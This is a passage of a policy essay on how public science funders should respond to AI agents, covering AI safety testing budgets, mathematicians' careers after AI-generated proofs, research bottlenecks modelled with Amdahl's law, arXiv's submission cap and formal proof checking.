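The White House's research priorities for fiscal 2028, in the memo attached to Kratsios's report, don't mention AI safety, alignment or the evaluation of AI systems. The memo lists six national missions, and the one for AI is the Genesis Mission. Kratsios and Vought tell agencies to invest in laboratories where they expect AI systems to "generate hypotheses, conduct experiments, interpret results, and iterate in real time", but they don't ask anyone to find out how reliably the systems do so. This is surprising, because the White House had called for funding similar to the Alignment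 Project's a year earlier. An agency could still pay for such work under the memo's heading of mathematics and computer science, or argue that independent tests are the kind of research that industry is unlikely to do by itself.

### Objections and replies

It is fair to expect AI companies to pay for these tests, since they profit from the products, but a company that pays for a test can choose a lenient tester or withhold a bad result. A government could charge companies a fee and let a public body choose the testers and publish everything. The Alignment Project already combines company money with public leadership. Until such a fee exists, refusing on principle to spend public money would mostly lead to fewer tests.

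The objection that safety research can make AI more powerful is harder to answer. A method that makes agents follow instructions reliably also makes them more useful, which speeds up their adoption. The UK government presented this as an advantage when it launched the Alignment Project, describing lack of trust as one of the largest barriers to using AI. Companies have good commercial reasons to pay for that kind of research anyway. Public funders would add more by paying for work that protects people but sells poorly, such as tests that expose faults or systems for detecting outbreaks. Some of this work can still make AI more powerful, because developers can also use a published test to train a better model.

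Clancy estimates that a one-year pause in all science would eventually shorten the average person's life by about ten weeks. It is also hard to restrict only the harmful research. Clancy quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that it is "never possible to separate the lions from the lambs" and thought any such separation would break down within a decade. But Clancy points out that a delay of several years could be valuable if AI is about to transform society, since defences might be ready by then. Neither argument for safety spending requires a general restriction. A funder can decline to support a few unusually dangerous experiments and pay for defences without restricting the rest of biology.

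Finally, test results go out of date quickly. The novices' trial ended in August 2025, and by the time its results appeared in February 2026, newer models were available. Forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey expected only 7% of an AI-assisted group to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, rising to 11% in 2030, but most had been wrong about the first trial. They also said that a fivefold benefit from AI would raise their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak from 0.3% to 0.7%. A government would want to know about such a change soon after it happened.

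This is a good reason not to spend much on any single test, but it strengthens the case for funding the staff, datasets and institutions needed to test each new generation of models. Much of the work in a trial goes into designing the tasks, equipping the laboratory and getting approval to involve people. A permanent team could do most of this once and repeat the trial every year with the latest models. It would need steady funding, which a one-off round of grants doesn't provide.

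## The case for funding people and open-ended research

A permanent team of testers would need scientists who know the subject well and don't work for the companies whose models they test. Training them takes years. Some researchers, many of them mathematicians, argue that trained people are the main product of public science, and that papers and proofs are closer to by-products. If so, a grant that produces a forgettable paper and a capable scientist has still succeeded. Scientists become more valuable as results become easier to produce, because somebody has to work out which results matter and what they mean.

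The argument combines several claims. Research trains the people who judge which questions are worth asking. Human understanding may be worth paying for in its own right. A country needs some experts who don't depend on AI companies, and scientists with many different interests will probably cover more topics than a few companies would. These claims don't all support the same budget. Mathematics is the best place to test them, because AI agents have changed it more than any other science.

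### Mathematics from June to December 2026

Mathematicians began to organise in response to AI before its biggest results arrived. In June, Sloman's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* (2026) reported on the Leiden Declaration, in which a group of researchers proposed rules to stop AI from overpowering people in the field. On 8 September, OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). Terence Tao, one of the 25, also posted it on his blog.

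The medallists object to what happens after AI solves a problem. When a person solved a famous problem, the solution usually contained a new idea, which other mathematicians discussed, simplified and eventually put in textbooks. AI companies often announce solutions in a rush, without a proper write-up or credit to earlier work. The medallists call problem solving "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and fear that mass-produced answers will damage the field. More than 7,000 people had signed their statement within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Tao's signature was notable because, as Howlett's *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* points out, he had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier.

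Unlike the medallists, most young mathematicians don't have secure jobs. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) adds that 76.3% expected more difficulty getting an academic post.

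The organisers recruited people through colleagues, mailing lists and group chats, and they warn against treating the survey as rigorous. Worried people may have been more likely to answer, and those who reported a lower chance of staying haven't necessarily decided to leave. But almost everyone replied before 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 further solutions to open problems, so people may have become more worried since.

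Some students have decided to leave mathematics. One wrote anonymously in Proofs and Prompts' *Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?* (2026) that they were leaving because the profession was turning into "something unrecognizable, something alien", not because of job security or AI's superior ability. Funding more jobs wouldn't keep people who no longer want to do the work.

In October, the Simons Foundation (2026), a private charity that supports mathematics and basic science, announced a $15 million effort to help mathematicians navigate the change. Even at a low salary of $40,000 a year, that would employ only 375 postdocs for one year. A week later, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard. One of their ten main recommendations, in Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), is that funding agencies put students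 and early-career mathematicians first. They also want agencies to form lasting partnerships with universities and AI companies, centred on trainees. The recommendation on students includes no sum and no proposal for what an agency should cut to pay for it.

The Harvard group was more specific about careers. It wants departments to stop giving most of the credit to whoever first proves a result, at least when an AI tool could have supplied the argument with little effort. It wants them to give more credit for clear explanations, good questions and maintaining shared projects. The group also suggests that job applicants could leave out future research plans during the transition.

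By late November, agents had also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and the chair and co-chair of AIM, a Dutch group, had drafted a plan for mathematics in the Netherlands. In that draft, *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, Brune and van Erven (2026) borrow Tao's description of a move from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance". Journals, prizes and doctoral programmes all developed when correct proofs of hard results were rare. Brune and van Erven want mathematicians to give higher status to digesting and communicating results. They presented the draft for discussion at a workshop on 4 December.

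Other sciences may not change as fast. In *Math 2.0*, Tao (2026) attributes the abundance to three features of proofs: a computer can check them, they need no physical experiment, and AI can train on a huge literature. He finds AI much weaker on tasks that are subjective, depend on the physical world or have little data. Most of biology depends on the physical world, so a biology student's job is probably safer for now than a mathematics student's.

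### Training and judgement

Students learn research by doing it, often on problems whose answers nobody needs. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026), himself a Fields medallist, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He started with cubes, unaware that Euler had settled that case more than 200 years earlier. He failed, but he noticed that if you take the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those, and so on, you eventually reach a constant. He then found the general rule for all powers. The work added nothing to mathematics, but Gowers says he learned a lot from it.

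A respondent to the survey by Brandenberger and colleagues got a first paper in a similar way, by doing a simple but tedious calculation for an older student, who then became the respondent's mentor. An AI agent could now do that calculation. The supervisor would have the answer sooner, but later employers and colleagues would lose the benefit of the student's training. Supervisors therefore have too little reason to train people, just as companies have too little reason to pay for basic research.

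This is a good argument for subsidising training, but only if the skills will still be useful. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) notes that people with mathematics doctorates have historically found excellent jobs outside universities because they can think analytically, and predicts that employers will keep wanting this skill. That may be right, but AI has become very good at this kind of reasoning, so we can't tell from past employment rates whether the demand will last.

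The case for human judgement is easier to support with current evidence. Agents are good at reaching a stated target but poor at choosing one, so a funder that buys more agents also needs people to direct them. Brune and van Erven make a similar point about mathematics, which has infinitely many possible questions but limited resources to answer them. But Etingof and Gerovitch concede that AI may eventually choose questions better than people do. A student who starts a doctorate in 2027 may work until the 2060s, so the weaknesses of agents in 2026 are a poor guide to the whole career.

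Funders may stop asking for human judgement before AI can replace it. *Who Will Lead Mathematical AI?* (Hofer, 2026) describes a meeting at which mathematicians heard that Japan had joined the Genesis Mission on condition that AI for mathematics be a priority. Hofer wonders why anyone had to insist, and suspects that officials who think AI will do the mathematics will consult mathematicians only after making the important decisions. Hofer calls this speculation, but an agency could easily prevent the problem by including mathematicians when it chooses its goals.

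### Understanding as something to buy

Understanding has practical value when people rely on a result. A bank that encrypts its customers' data or a regulator that approves a vaccine needs someone who can explain the underlying mathematics and answer for mistakes. Brune and van Erven argue, much as Mo does, that only people can be accountable in this way. Their argument applies much more to cryptography and medical statistics than to the purest branches of mathematics.

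For those branches, supporters have to claim that understanding is valuable even if nobody uses it. *Following the “mathocalypse,” mathematicians consider the future* (Chu, 2026) describes a panel discussion at which Tristan Buckmaster of New York University said, "For math to be important, it has to have human understanding." Etingof and Gerovitch add that society has long paid for pure mathematics partly for the sake of knowledge, and this reason doesn't disappear when AI finds the proofs. A proof that no one understands would leave the public with little of what it was paying for. But this puts pure mathematics in the same position as a museum or an orchestra. Taxpayers may well want to support it, but the argument doesn't establish how much they should spend.

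Proofs and Prompts also published a reply to the medallists from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind. He agrees that understanding is the true value of mathematics, but says that what counts as understanding keeps changing. Mathematicians already accept the classification of finite simple groups, a proof too long for any individual to absorb fully. Nguyen expects groups of people to interpret AI proofs in the same way. His employer sells AI, but the example is fair. It also supports funding people, because interpreting such proofs takes a whole community.

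The disagreement is partly about what counts as progress. *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress* (Kasirzadeh, 2026) contrasts a "checklist model", in which mathematicians advance by solving a list of famous problems, with an open-ended model, in which the problems worth solving change with human purposes. A funder who accepts the checklist model should buy computing, while one who accepts the open-ended model also needs to fund people and will find it harder to tell whether the money is producing progress.

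Sanderson (2026), who makes popular mathematics videos, proposes a partial solution in *If math is more than proof*. Universities would give new and compelling "motivated explanations" the kind of academic credit they have given to proofs of open problems. An agency could also commission explanations and test whether students who read one can solve related problems. AI can write explanations too, so a funder would have to compare them with those written by people instead of assuming that people do it better.

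### Experts outside the companies

Before OpenAI released its hundreds of proofs, it approached several mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board. They instead formed an independent group, with OpenAI's agreement. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) has nine members, including Martin Hairer, who signed the medallists' declaration, and Gowers, who did not. The members are unpaid and publish their recommendations.

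AGMAI's members can afford to work unpaid because universities and research institutes already employ them. Public salaries therefore support people who can tell a company it is wrong without losing their income, a benefit that doesn't appear in any grant report. But AGMAI can only advise, and OpenAI decides what to release.

Producing nine experts doesn't require training thousands of doctoral students, but nobody can predict which field will need independent experts next, and training them takes too long to start after the need appears. Tao's *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world* (2026) quotes a summary of a British academy's report that lists independent verification among the priorities for the mathematical sciences, together with education and access to AI. A funder that wants experts to be available when needed should support a modest number in many fields rather than train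 as many people as possible in the popular ones.

### Does AI narrow science?

In the largest study of variety in research, Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology (*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, 2024, later accepted by *Nature*). They trained a language model to identify papers that used AI methods and checked a sample of its choices against experts' labels. The model identified about 311,000 such papers, or 0.75% of the total.

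Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year and received 4.84 times as many citations as those who didn't. To measure variety, Hao and colleagues mapped every paper so that papers on similar subjects sat close together. They then drew equal-sized batches of AI and non-AI papers and compared the range of subjects in each. The range was typically 4.63% narrower for the AI papers. This pattern appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 smaller fields.

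AI use was also associated with 22% less engagement between scientists. Hao and colleagues think researchers crowd into subjects with plenty of data because AI methods work there. They found almost no link between AI adoption and a topic's funding priority or earlier impact.

These results don't show that science as a whole has narrowed. AI papers were a tiny share of the total, and scientists who used other methods may have covered the neglected topics. The software may also overstate how similar papers' subjects are when the papers use similar methods. Most of the evidence comes from older kinds of machine learning, and the study leaves out mathematics and computer science. It is still uncertain whether today's agents have the same effect.

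*Does artificial intelligence advance science?* (2026) offers more hopeful evidence. It links AI use to more novel papers and more citations, though the results depend heavily on how scientists use AI. The two studies could both be right, because many papers can each contain something new and still concentrate on the same few datasets.

Funders risk adding to the crowding through their own rules. If every agency followed Kratsios's advice to begin with data-rich problems, public money would go to the subjects that AI already draws scientists towards. Some public money should therefore go to scientists who choose their own topics.

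### What happens when funders back people

The best-known evidence comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity that funds biomedical scientists instead of projects. It supports them for several years, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared HHMI's scientists with similarly accomplished ones on NIH grants, which have shorter review cycles and more fixed aims. They estimated that HHMI support raised the number of papers by 39% and the number in the top 1% for citations by 96%. HHMI's scientists also explored newer subjects and, as expected of people taking bigger risks, produced more flops.

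It is hard to know how much of this was due to freedom. HHMI also provides generous money and prestige, and its selectors may have spotted promise that the scientists' past records didn't show. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, tried to separate the factors by asking American academics how they would respond to hypothetical grants of different lengths and sizes. Longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks, and the effects were small. The academics also said they would give up very little money for a longer grant. These were survey answers, so real grants might change behaviour more.

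Together, the studies support giving some long grants to people, but not moving all funding to them. They also suggest that a long grant does little to make young scientists bolder if they are worried about getting a permanent job. AI is another reason to make grants flexible. A mathematician who won a five-year grant in January 2026 to study Erdős's unit distance problem would have needed a new plan by the end of May, while one with a grant to work on geometry could have moved on to another problem.

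### Students or computing

One of the young mathematicians in the survey imagined an administrator choosing between giving a professor 2,000 worth of AI use and hiring a postdoc at 40,000 a year. The respondent did not trust the administrator to choose well. A professor with a fixed budget faces the same temptation to choose AI over a postdoc, especially if the next grant depends on how many papers the group publishes.

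The study by Hao and colleagues partly supports this worry. Teams that used AI had 1.99 junior scientists on average, compared with 2.89 in other teams. That is 31% fewer, while the number of established scientists was only 11% lower. However, junior scientists who used AI took about 7.3 years to lead their first project, compared with 8.7 years for those who didn't. AI may therefore help the young people who get in while reducing the number of places for others, though small teams may simply have been quicker to adopt it.

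Smaller teams don't necessarily mean fewer jobs. At these averages, a field that wrote 45% more papers would have as many junior authorships as before. Supporters of AI expect something like this, because a small group with good agents can attempt projects that used to need a large one. Another respondent thought it equally plausible that AI would increase the demand for mathematicians, since more of them would have to keep up with it. But more authorships don't guarantee more paid positions, because output can grow a great deal without new hiring if each student contributes to more papers.

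At present, AI agents work better with people than without them. When they run a project alone, they write papers that experts reject, so a laboratory that replaced all its students with computing would probably produce worse research, though it might publish more. An agency can remove the temptation to replace students by awarding fellowships directly to them, because a professor can't convert a student's fellowship into computing time. It could also pay for the students' AI tools. Of the survey respondents who said how they paid for subscriptions, 62% used at least some of their own money.

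Fellowships would also reduce supervisors' control over young researchers. In *On the future of the PhD and organizing intelligence*, the blogger nescio13 (2026) complains that a few powerful supervisors distribute money from a few sources and so pick the next generation of researchers. nescio13 attributes AI companies' success in mathematics partly to the field having organised itself around a public list of problems. Fellowships would let students choose more varied topics, though it isn't clear that they would, since they too want to impress future employers.

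### How many doctoral places?

American universities award about 2,000 doctorates a year in mathematics and statistics, according to an NSF count cited in *The Mathematicians Are the AI Higher Ed Canary* (Saunders, 2026). Dartmouth College won't admit any new mathematics doctoral students next year, as it tries to cut its spending by $50 million. D'Agostino (2026), who earned a doctorate there, argues in *It Is a Small Math Program* that the field needs more programmes like it. In *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, the computer scientist Amit Sahai (2026) accepts that AI systems already produce beautiful new ideas and that everyone will soon struggle to keep up with them, but he expects the need for mathematicians to grow.

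Doctoral students in mathematics would certainly have work to do. OpenAI released about 700 results in October. Assigning one student to each, to work out what it meant and how it connected to earlier research, would take about a third as many students as earn mathematics doctorates in America each year. But many of the results won't deserve that much attention, and agents will help to explain the rest. Mathematicians also stand to benefit from the conclusion that more mathematicians are needed.

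The strongest reason not to cut student places quickly is that cuts are hard to reverse. A university can buy more computing within weeks, but a department that stops admitting students will have few new experts to hire or consult five years later. Keeping the places for a few more years would cost far less than rebuilding a field. This argument supports delaying cuts, and it weakens each year if agents keep improving and graduates can't find work that uses their training.

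The case for funding people doesn't support training students for the same careers as before. An agency could keep the number of places roughly steady for now, but spread them over more subjects and pay for doctorates that combine mathematics with biology, AI safety or checking AI-generated results. Some students should still learn to prove things without AI, since they may need that skill to judge what an AI agent produces. Universities should also publish how many recent graduates found permanent academic jobs, so that applicants can decide whether to take the risk.

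## Where research is held up once ideas are cheap

People who disagree about what public money should buy often disagree about what slows research down. An agency should pay for more AI if good ideas are scarce, but if laboratories can't keep up with the ideas they already have, more AI will mostly lengthen the queue of ideas waiting to be tested. Part of this disagreement can be settled with arithmetic.

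### The arithmetic of a slow step

Suppose a project takes 100 weeks. Thinking, which includes reading, forming hypotheses and analysing data, takes 40 weeks, and experiments take the other 60. An agency could speed up the thinking with AI, double the laboratory's capacity, or do both:

| | Thinking (weeks) | Experiments (weeks) | Total (weeks) | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 40 | 60 | 100 | 1 |
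| Thinking ten times faster | 4 | 60 | 64 | 1.56 |
| Instant thinking | 0 | 60 | 60 | 1.67 |
| Twice the laboratory capacity | 40 | 30 | 70 | 1.43 |
| Faster thinking and twice the capacity | 4 | 30 | 34 | 2.94 |

Even if the thinking took no time, the project could be no more than 1.67 times as fast, because the experiments would still take 60 weeks. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. A team that runs one project after another would finish 56% more projects with AI alone and 43% more with the bigger laboratory alone, but 194% more with both.

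AI can speed up a project much less when thinking is a smaller part of the work. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman considers a biomedical project in which reading and forming hypotheses take 5% of the time. Making those tasks a hundred times faster would shorten the project by less than 5%.

### A rule for the next dollar

Once AI has cut the thinking to 4 weeks, another tenfold improvement would save only 3.6 weeks, while making the laboratory work 10% faster would save 5.5 weeks. The time saved by speeding up a step depends on how long that step still takes, so a large advance in AI can save less time than a small improvement in the laboratory.

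Doubling the laboratory's capacity saves 30 weeks, about eight times as much as the second improvement in AI, but the AI is the better purchase if the laboratory expansion costs ten times as much. A funder who wants results sooner should therefore estimate the weeks saved per dollar at each step, spend on the best one, and recalculate as that step gets shorter.

A funder that wants reliable findings has to count how many its projects produce, as well as how many weeks they take. Replication makes a project take longer, so an agency that counted only weeks would never pay for it. But if half the findings in a field are wrong, a replication may be the cheapest way to get one more result that people can use.

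### Four fields, four answers

AI can speed up nearly every part of a project in pure mathematics. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) expects sufficiently capable AI to multiply progress enormously in mathematics and software design, but perhaps only modestly in drug development and particle physics. The slow step in mathematics is increasingly getting people to understand the proofs. An agency that wants mathematics people can use should therefore pay people to explain the answers AI has found, as well as buying computing. If it only wants answers, it should just buy computing.

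Furnace time limits how fast researchers can make new inorganic materials, as in the Berkeley group's battery laboratory. Samples can bake side by side, so adding furnaces produces results faster. The main alternative is to select better candidates. If AI raised the share that form as predicted from one in ten to one in five, it would speed up the work as much as doubling the number of furnaces. The agency should choose whichever costs less.

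Waiting takes up much of the time in drug research. Blekhman lists 12 to 18 months for a grant, years to recruit patients, and many months to breed suitable mice and get ethics approval. If a four-year project first has to wait 18 months for its grant, a decision within a month would shorten the whole process by about a quarter. Capable, a start-up in San Francisco, says it can go from an AI drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six modules in its platform designs drugs, and Blekhman attributes the speed to Capable's own animal facility, protocols approved in advance, and veterinarians on standby. A public agency could similarly pay for permanent networks of trial hospitals and more ethics staff.

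*Science Infrastructure in the Age of AI* points out that particle physicists already have more hypotheses than their instruments can test. But a funding agency can't buy a new collider a little at a time, because a partly built one produces no discoveries. The agency decides whether to build one perhaps once in a generation. Between those decisions, extra money can only buy things like longer running hours or better analysis of existing data. AI may be very good value for the analysis, even though a shortage of instruments is the main constraint.

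### Ideas that get harder to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) studies whole industries and treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. It finds that the number of researchers has risen substantially while their productivity has fallen sharply. The density of computer chips, for example, has doubled at regular intervals since the early 1970s, but keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then.

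If research productivity keeps falling at the same rate, a one-time speed-up from AI will wear off. Making chip research 1.67 times as productive would offset only about eight years of the decline.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* disputes the use of steady exponential growth as the standard. It points out that 25 doublings have made chips about 32 million times as dense, so it is hardly surprising that the next doubling takes more people than the first. This is a fair objection to calling the researchers less productive, but a government that wants growth to continue at the same rate still has to pay for the extra research.

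### Weak links

In newer models, machines take over some of the work and people still do the rest. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call the scarcest tasks "weak links" because they limit total output however much the machines produce.

The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. At zero, a project needs thinking and experiments in fixed proportions, so extra ideas are useless without more experiments. At one or above, no step is essential, and unlimited thinking gives unlimited progress. Amdahl's law corresponds to an elasticity of one half.

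Suppose thinking accounts for a share *s* of a project's cost and AI makes it infinitely productive. If σ is the elasticity and nothing else changes, Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a gain of (1/(1 − *s*)) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ). Benjamin Jones also lets the research team move the money it saves on thinking to the remaining steps, which raises the power to 1/(1 − σ). If thinking takes 40% of the budget, the two formulas give these speeds:

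| Elasticity | Spending on experiments stays the same | Money saved goes to experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 0.75 | 4.6 | 7.7 |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

Instant thinking cuts the 100-week project to 60 weeks. Moving the money once spent on thinking to experiments raises their share of the budget from 60% to 100%, so the team can run them 1.67 times as fast and finish in 36 weeks. An agency that kept its old division of spending after thinking became cheap would lose much of the benefit.

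Estimates of the elasticity are indirect. Jones cites a study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields that found it below one in every one, with a typical value of about one half. But that study compared teams made up of different people, not AI and laboratories. As an informal check, Jones notes that a computer can do in a minute a regression calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate.

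With an elasticity of one half, progress could not become ten times as fast until AI took over about half of the research tasks people now do, however good it was at those tasks. Extending AI to another task can therefore be worth more than improving it at tasks it already does. Similarly, Jones and Tonetti estimate that the US would have lost 87% of its productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, even if their existing kinds of machines had kept improving. The 87% figure relies on ChatGPT's estimates of when each task was automated, which Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement", and it falls to as low as 57% with a lower elasticity.

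Their forecasts vary much more. In their model, machines automate research as well as production, so automation leads to ideas that lead to more automation. If AI resembles past automation, annual growth reaches only about 2.5% by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, income becomes infinite by about 2060, unless people always have to do some essential tasks. The forecasts differ too much to guide a research budget, but they show how much growth depends on the last few tasks that need people.

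Other models differ on how long bottlenecks last. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes work by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a growing supply of AI researchers isn't enough to keep progress accelerating. Unless AI also becomes capable of more kinds of work, the tasks it can't do take up a growing share of the cost and eventually limit the rate of progress.

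*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) suggests that agencies should invest more in tasks with little data when tasks can't easily replace one another. Kratsios instead advises the government to begin with problems that have plenty of data. That may produce the quickest successes, but the neglected problems could hold back everything that depends on them.

### Fewer and better experiments

The limit of 1.67 holds only if the project needs as many experiments as before. If AI halved that number by choosing better hypotheses, the effect would be the same as doubling the laboratory's capacity. If the project needed only a tenth as many experiments, it would take 4 weeks of thinking and 6 of experiments, ten times as fast as before with no new equipment. Thinking would then be what the economists call a substitute for experiments.

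AI can already choose which ideas to test in some fields. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less computing time than the best human experts on Jaffe and Sherburn's machine-learning problems, but those problems gave quick, reliable feedback, which biologists seldom get. Co-Scientist's choices of what to test for liver fibrosis also led to fewer wasted tests than an expert's, but the sample was tiny.

Some experiments, such as clinical trials, are much harder to replace, because regulators will still want evidence from patients however well AI designs a drug. AI could reduce the number of drugs that fail in trials, which would produce more cures per trial without making each trial shorter. Jones cites AlphaFold as a warning, because it made one part of drug design vastly more productive without greatly speeding up the whole process.

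### More papers

AI has already eased one bottleneck in research, the work of writing papers. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online without waiting for peer review. They used a detector to find each author's first AI-assisted abstract, then compared the author's later output with that of similar authors who hadn't adopted AI. Adopters' output rose by 36% on arXiv (mainly mathematics, physics and computer science), 53% on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% on SSRN (social sciences).

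The increase was largest for people likely to find English difficult. It ranged from 43% to 89% for scholars with Asian names at Asian institutions, and from 24% to 46% for those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. Writing in a second language had evidently been a serious obstacle for many scientists, and removing it is a benefit even if doing so produces no discoveries.

The study also found that good prose had stopped being a sign of good research. Papers with more complex language were more likely to get into a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. A busy editor can therefore no longer use the writing as a shortcut for judging the research, though this doesn't mean that AI-assisted papers were worse on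 average.

Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the extra output. They could detect adoption only when an author posted a paper, so they may have counted authors as adopters just as those authors entered a productive period. Their data end in June 2024, before AI agents could do much research.

Submissions have risen much faster since then. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that arXiv's monthly submissions roughly doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then roughly doubled again to 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 papers also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators.

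On 1 October, arXiv introduced a stopgap limit of two submissions a month per submitter. It still received 42,000 papers that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October is a day longer than September, so the daily rate barely changed, and one month is too short to judge the policy.

Avasthi (2026) objects to the limit, arguing that the supply of moderators now determines how much science enters the record each month. Someone who uses AI and automated equipment may get from a question to a result in days, and the limit applies to good papers as well as bad ones. Moderators' time has become a bottleneck whether or not the extra papers contain knowledge. A public agency could help relieve it by paying for moderators and better screening tools, which would cost far less than building a laboratory.

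### Could AI slow science down?

In *Could AI slow science?* (July 2025), Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that publishing more papers could slow progress. They note that annual publications grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the available measures, stayed constant or slowed. They compare speeding up production to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the delay.

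They describe several ways this could happen. Scientists can read only so many papers, so in a crowded field they may stick to famous ones and miss new ideas. Universities reward publications, which encourages safe projects. Errors also waste the time of everyone who builds on them, and older kinds of machine learning had already led to errors in more than 600 papers across 30 fields. Better predictions can also prolong belief in a wrong theory. For example, astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe predicted the planets' movements very accurately by adding more small circles to the orbits.

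Some evidence suggests that progress has slowed, but it isn't conclusive. About 90% of the discoveries that won Nobel Prizes in 1970 had appeared in the previous 20 years, compared with 50% in 2015. Important discoveries may have become rarer, or committees may take longer to recognise them. Another measure uses citations to identify papers that disrupt their fields, but it doesn't classify AlphaFold as disruptive.

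Kusumegi and colleagues found some evidence that AI doesn't steer everyone to the same famous papers. After Microsoft added an AI chatbot to its Bing search engine, people who reached arXiv through Bing began opening newer and less-cited papers, relative to people who came through Google. Scientists who adopted AI also cited slightly newer work and didn't shift towards papers that were already famous. But scientists who read more widely don't necessarily work on more varied problems, and Hao and colleagues found that papers that used AI covered a narrower range of topics.

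A reader of the essay objected that it described the AI of July 2025, while the optimistic forecasts it disputed were about much more capable systems. That objection is stronger now that agents have settled long-standing open problems in mathematics, which makes it hard to argue that AI only produces more papers. The essay's warning about incentives still applies to the rest of science, because universities can reward publications no matter how capable AI becomes.

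Narayanan and Kapoor advise funders to support metascience, tools that find errors, and scientific training, and to stop paying scientists to adopt AI, since scientists are already adopting it quickly. The advice about adoption is too general. It makes sense for literature-review software that scientists will use without encouragement, but not necessarily for an expensive model of a material or a cell that no company will build.

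### Finding the bottleneck in a particular field

An agency could see where projects spend their time by recording when each one applied for money, received it, got ethics approval, requested an instrument, used it and published. These dates would also show how the time spent on each stage changed as scientists adopted AI. If analysis time fell from three months to one week while the wait for a microscope doubled, the agency would have good reason to look into access to microscopes.

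Queue length can still be misleading, because applicants may submit poor ideas when instrument time is free, so the agency should also track the share of tested hypotheses that succeed. If the queue grows while the success rate holds steady, the field probably needs more capacity. If the success rate falls as the queue grows, better selection may be cheaper than adding capacity.

A reader's comment on Blekhman's essay suggests a simple way to test how well an AI system selects candidates for experiments. When a laboratory tests the system's top-ranked candidates, it should also test two or three that the system ranked lower, and repeat this across many experiments. If the top-ranked candidates succeed no more often than the others, the ranking isn't saving any laboratory time, even if experts find it sensible.

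Jones proposes that researchers list the tasks in a field, compare the cost of AI and people at each, and then vary the amount of work on different tasks to see how the final result changes. Part of this already exists for machine learning in a test called PaperBench, which divides the replication of 20 papers into 8,316 tasks that people can grade separately. In 2025, the best AI system could complete about 21% of the work. An equivalent for biology would have to include laboratory work and waiting times, or it would miss the steps most likely to cause delays.

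The most direct test would be for a funding agency to randomly give some laboratories AI agents, some extra instrument time, some both and some neither, then count the independently confirmed results after three years. If every project resembled the 100-week project, the laboratories with both would finish 194% more projects than those with neither. If the laboratories with agents alone did almost as well as those with both, the agency could postpone the new instruments. It would have to update the agents during the experiment and repeat the comparison regularly, because the slow step may change between 2027 and 2030.

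## Whether AI can also do the checking

Checking is one of the slow steps that agents might speed up next. If checking became as cheap as producing results, funders would have less reason to set money aside for it, because any laboratory could check its own work and everyone else's for a few dollars. This has largely happened for mathematical proofs and is starting to happen for papers that use code to analyse existing data. But software can do only part of the checking for claims about cells, materials or people.

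### How a computer checks a proof

The most reliable method is formal verification, in which a computer checks a proof written in a precise language such as Lean. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, someone first defines an even number as twice some whole number, then states the theorem and writes the proof as code. If the two numbers are 2*m* and 2*n*, their sum is 2(*m* + *n*), which is twice a whole number. Lean checks that each step follows from the definitions, the rules of logic or a theorem it has already checked. Longer proofs work the same way and draw on a large shared library of checked mathematics.

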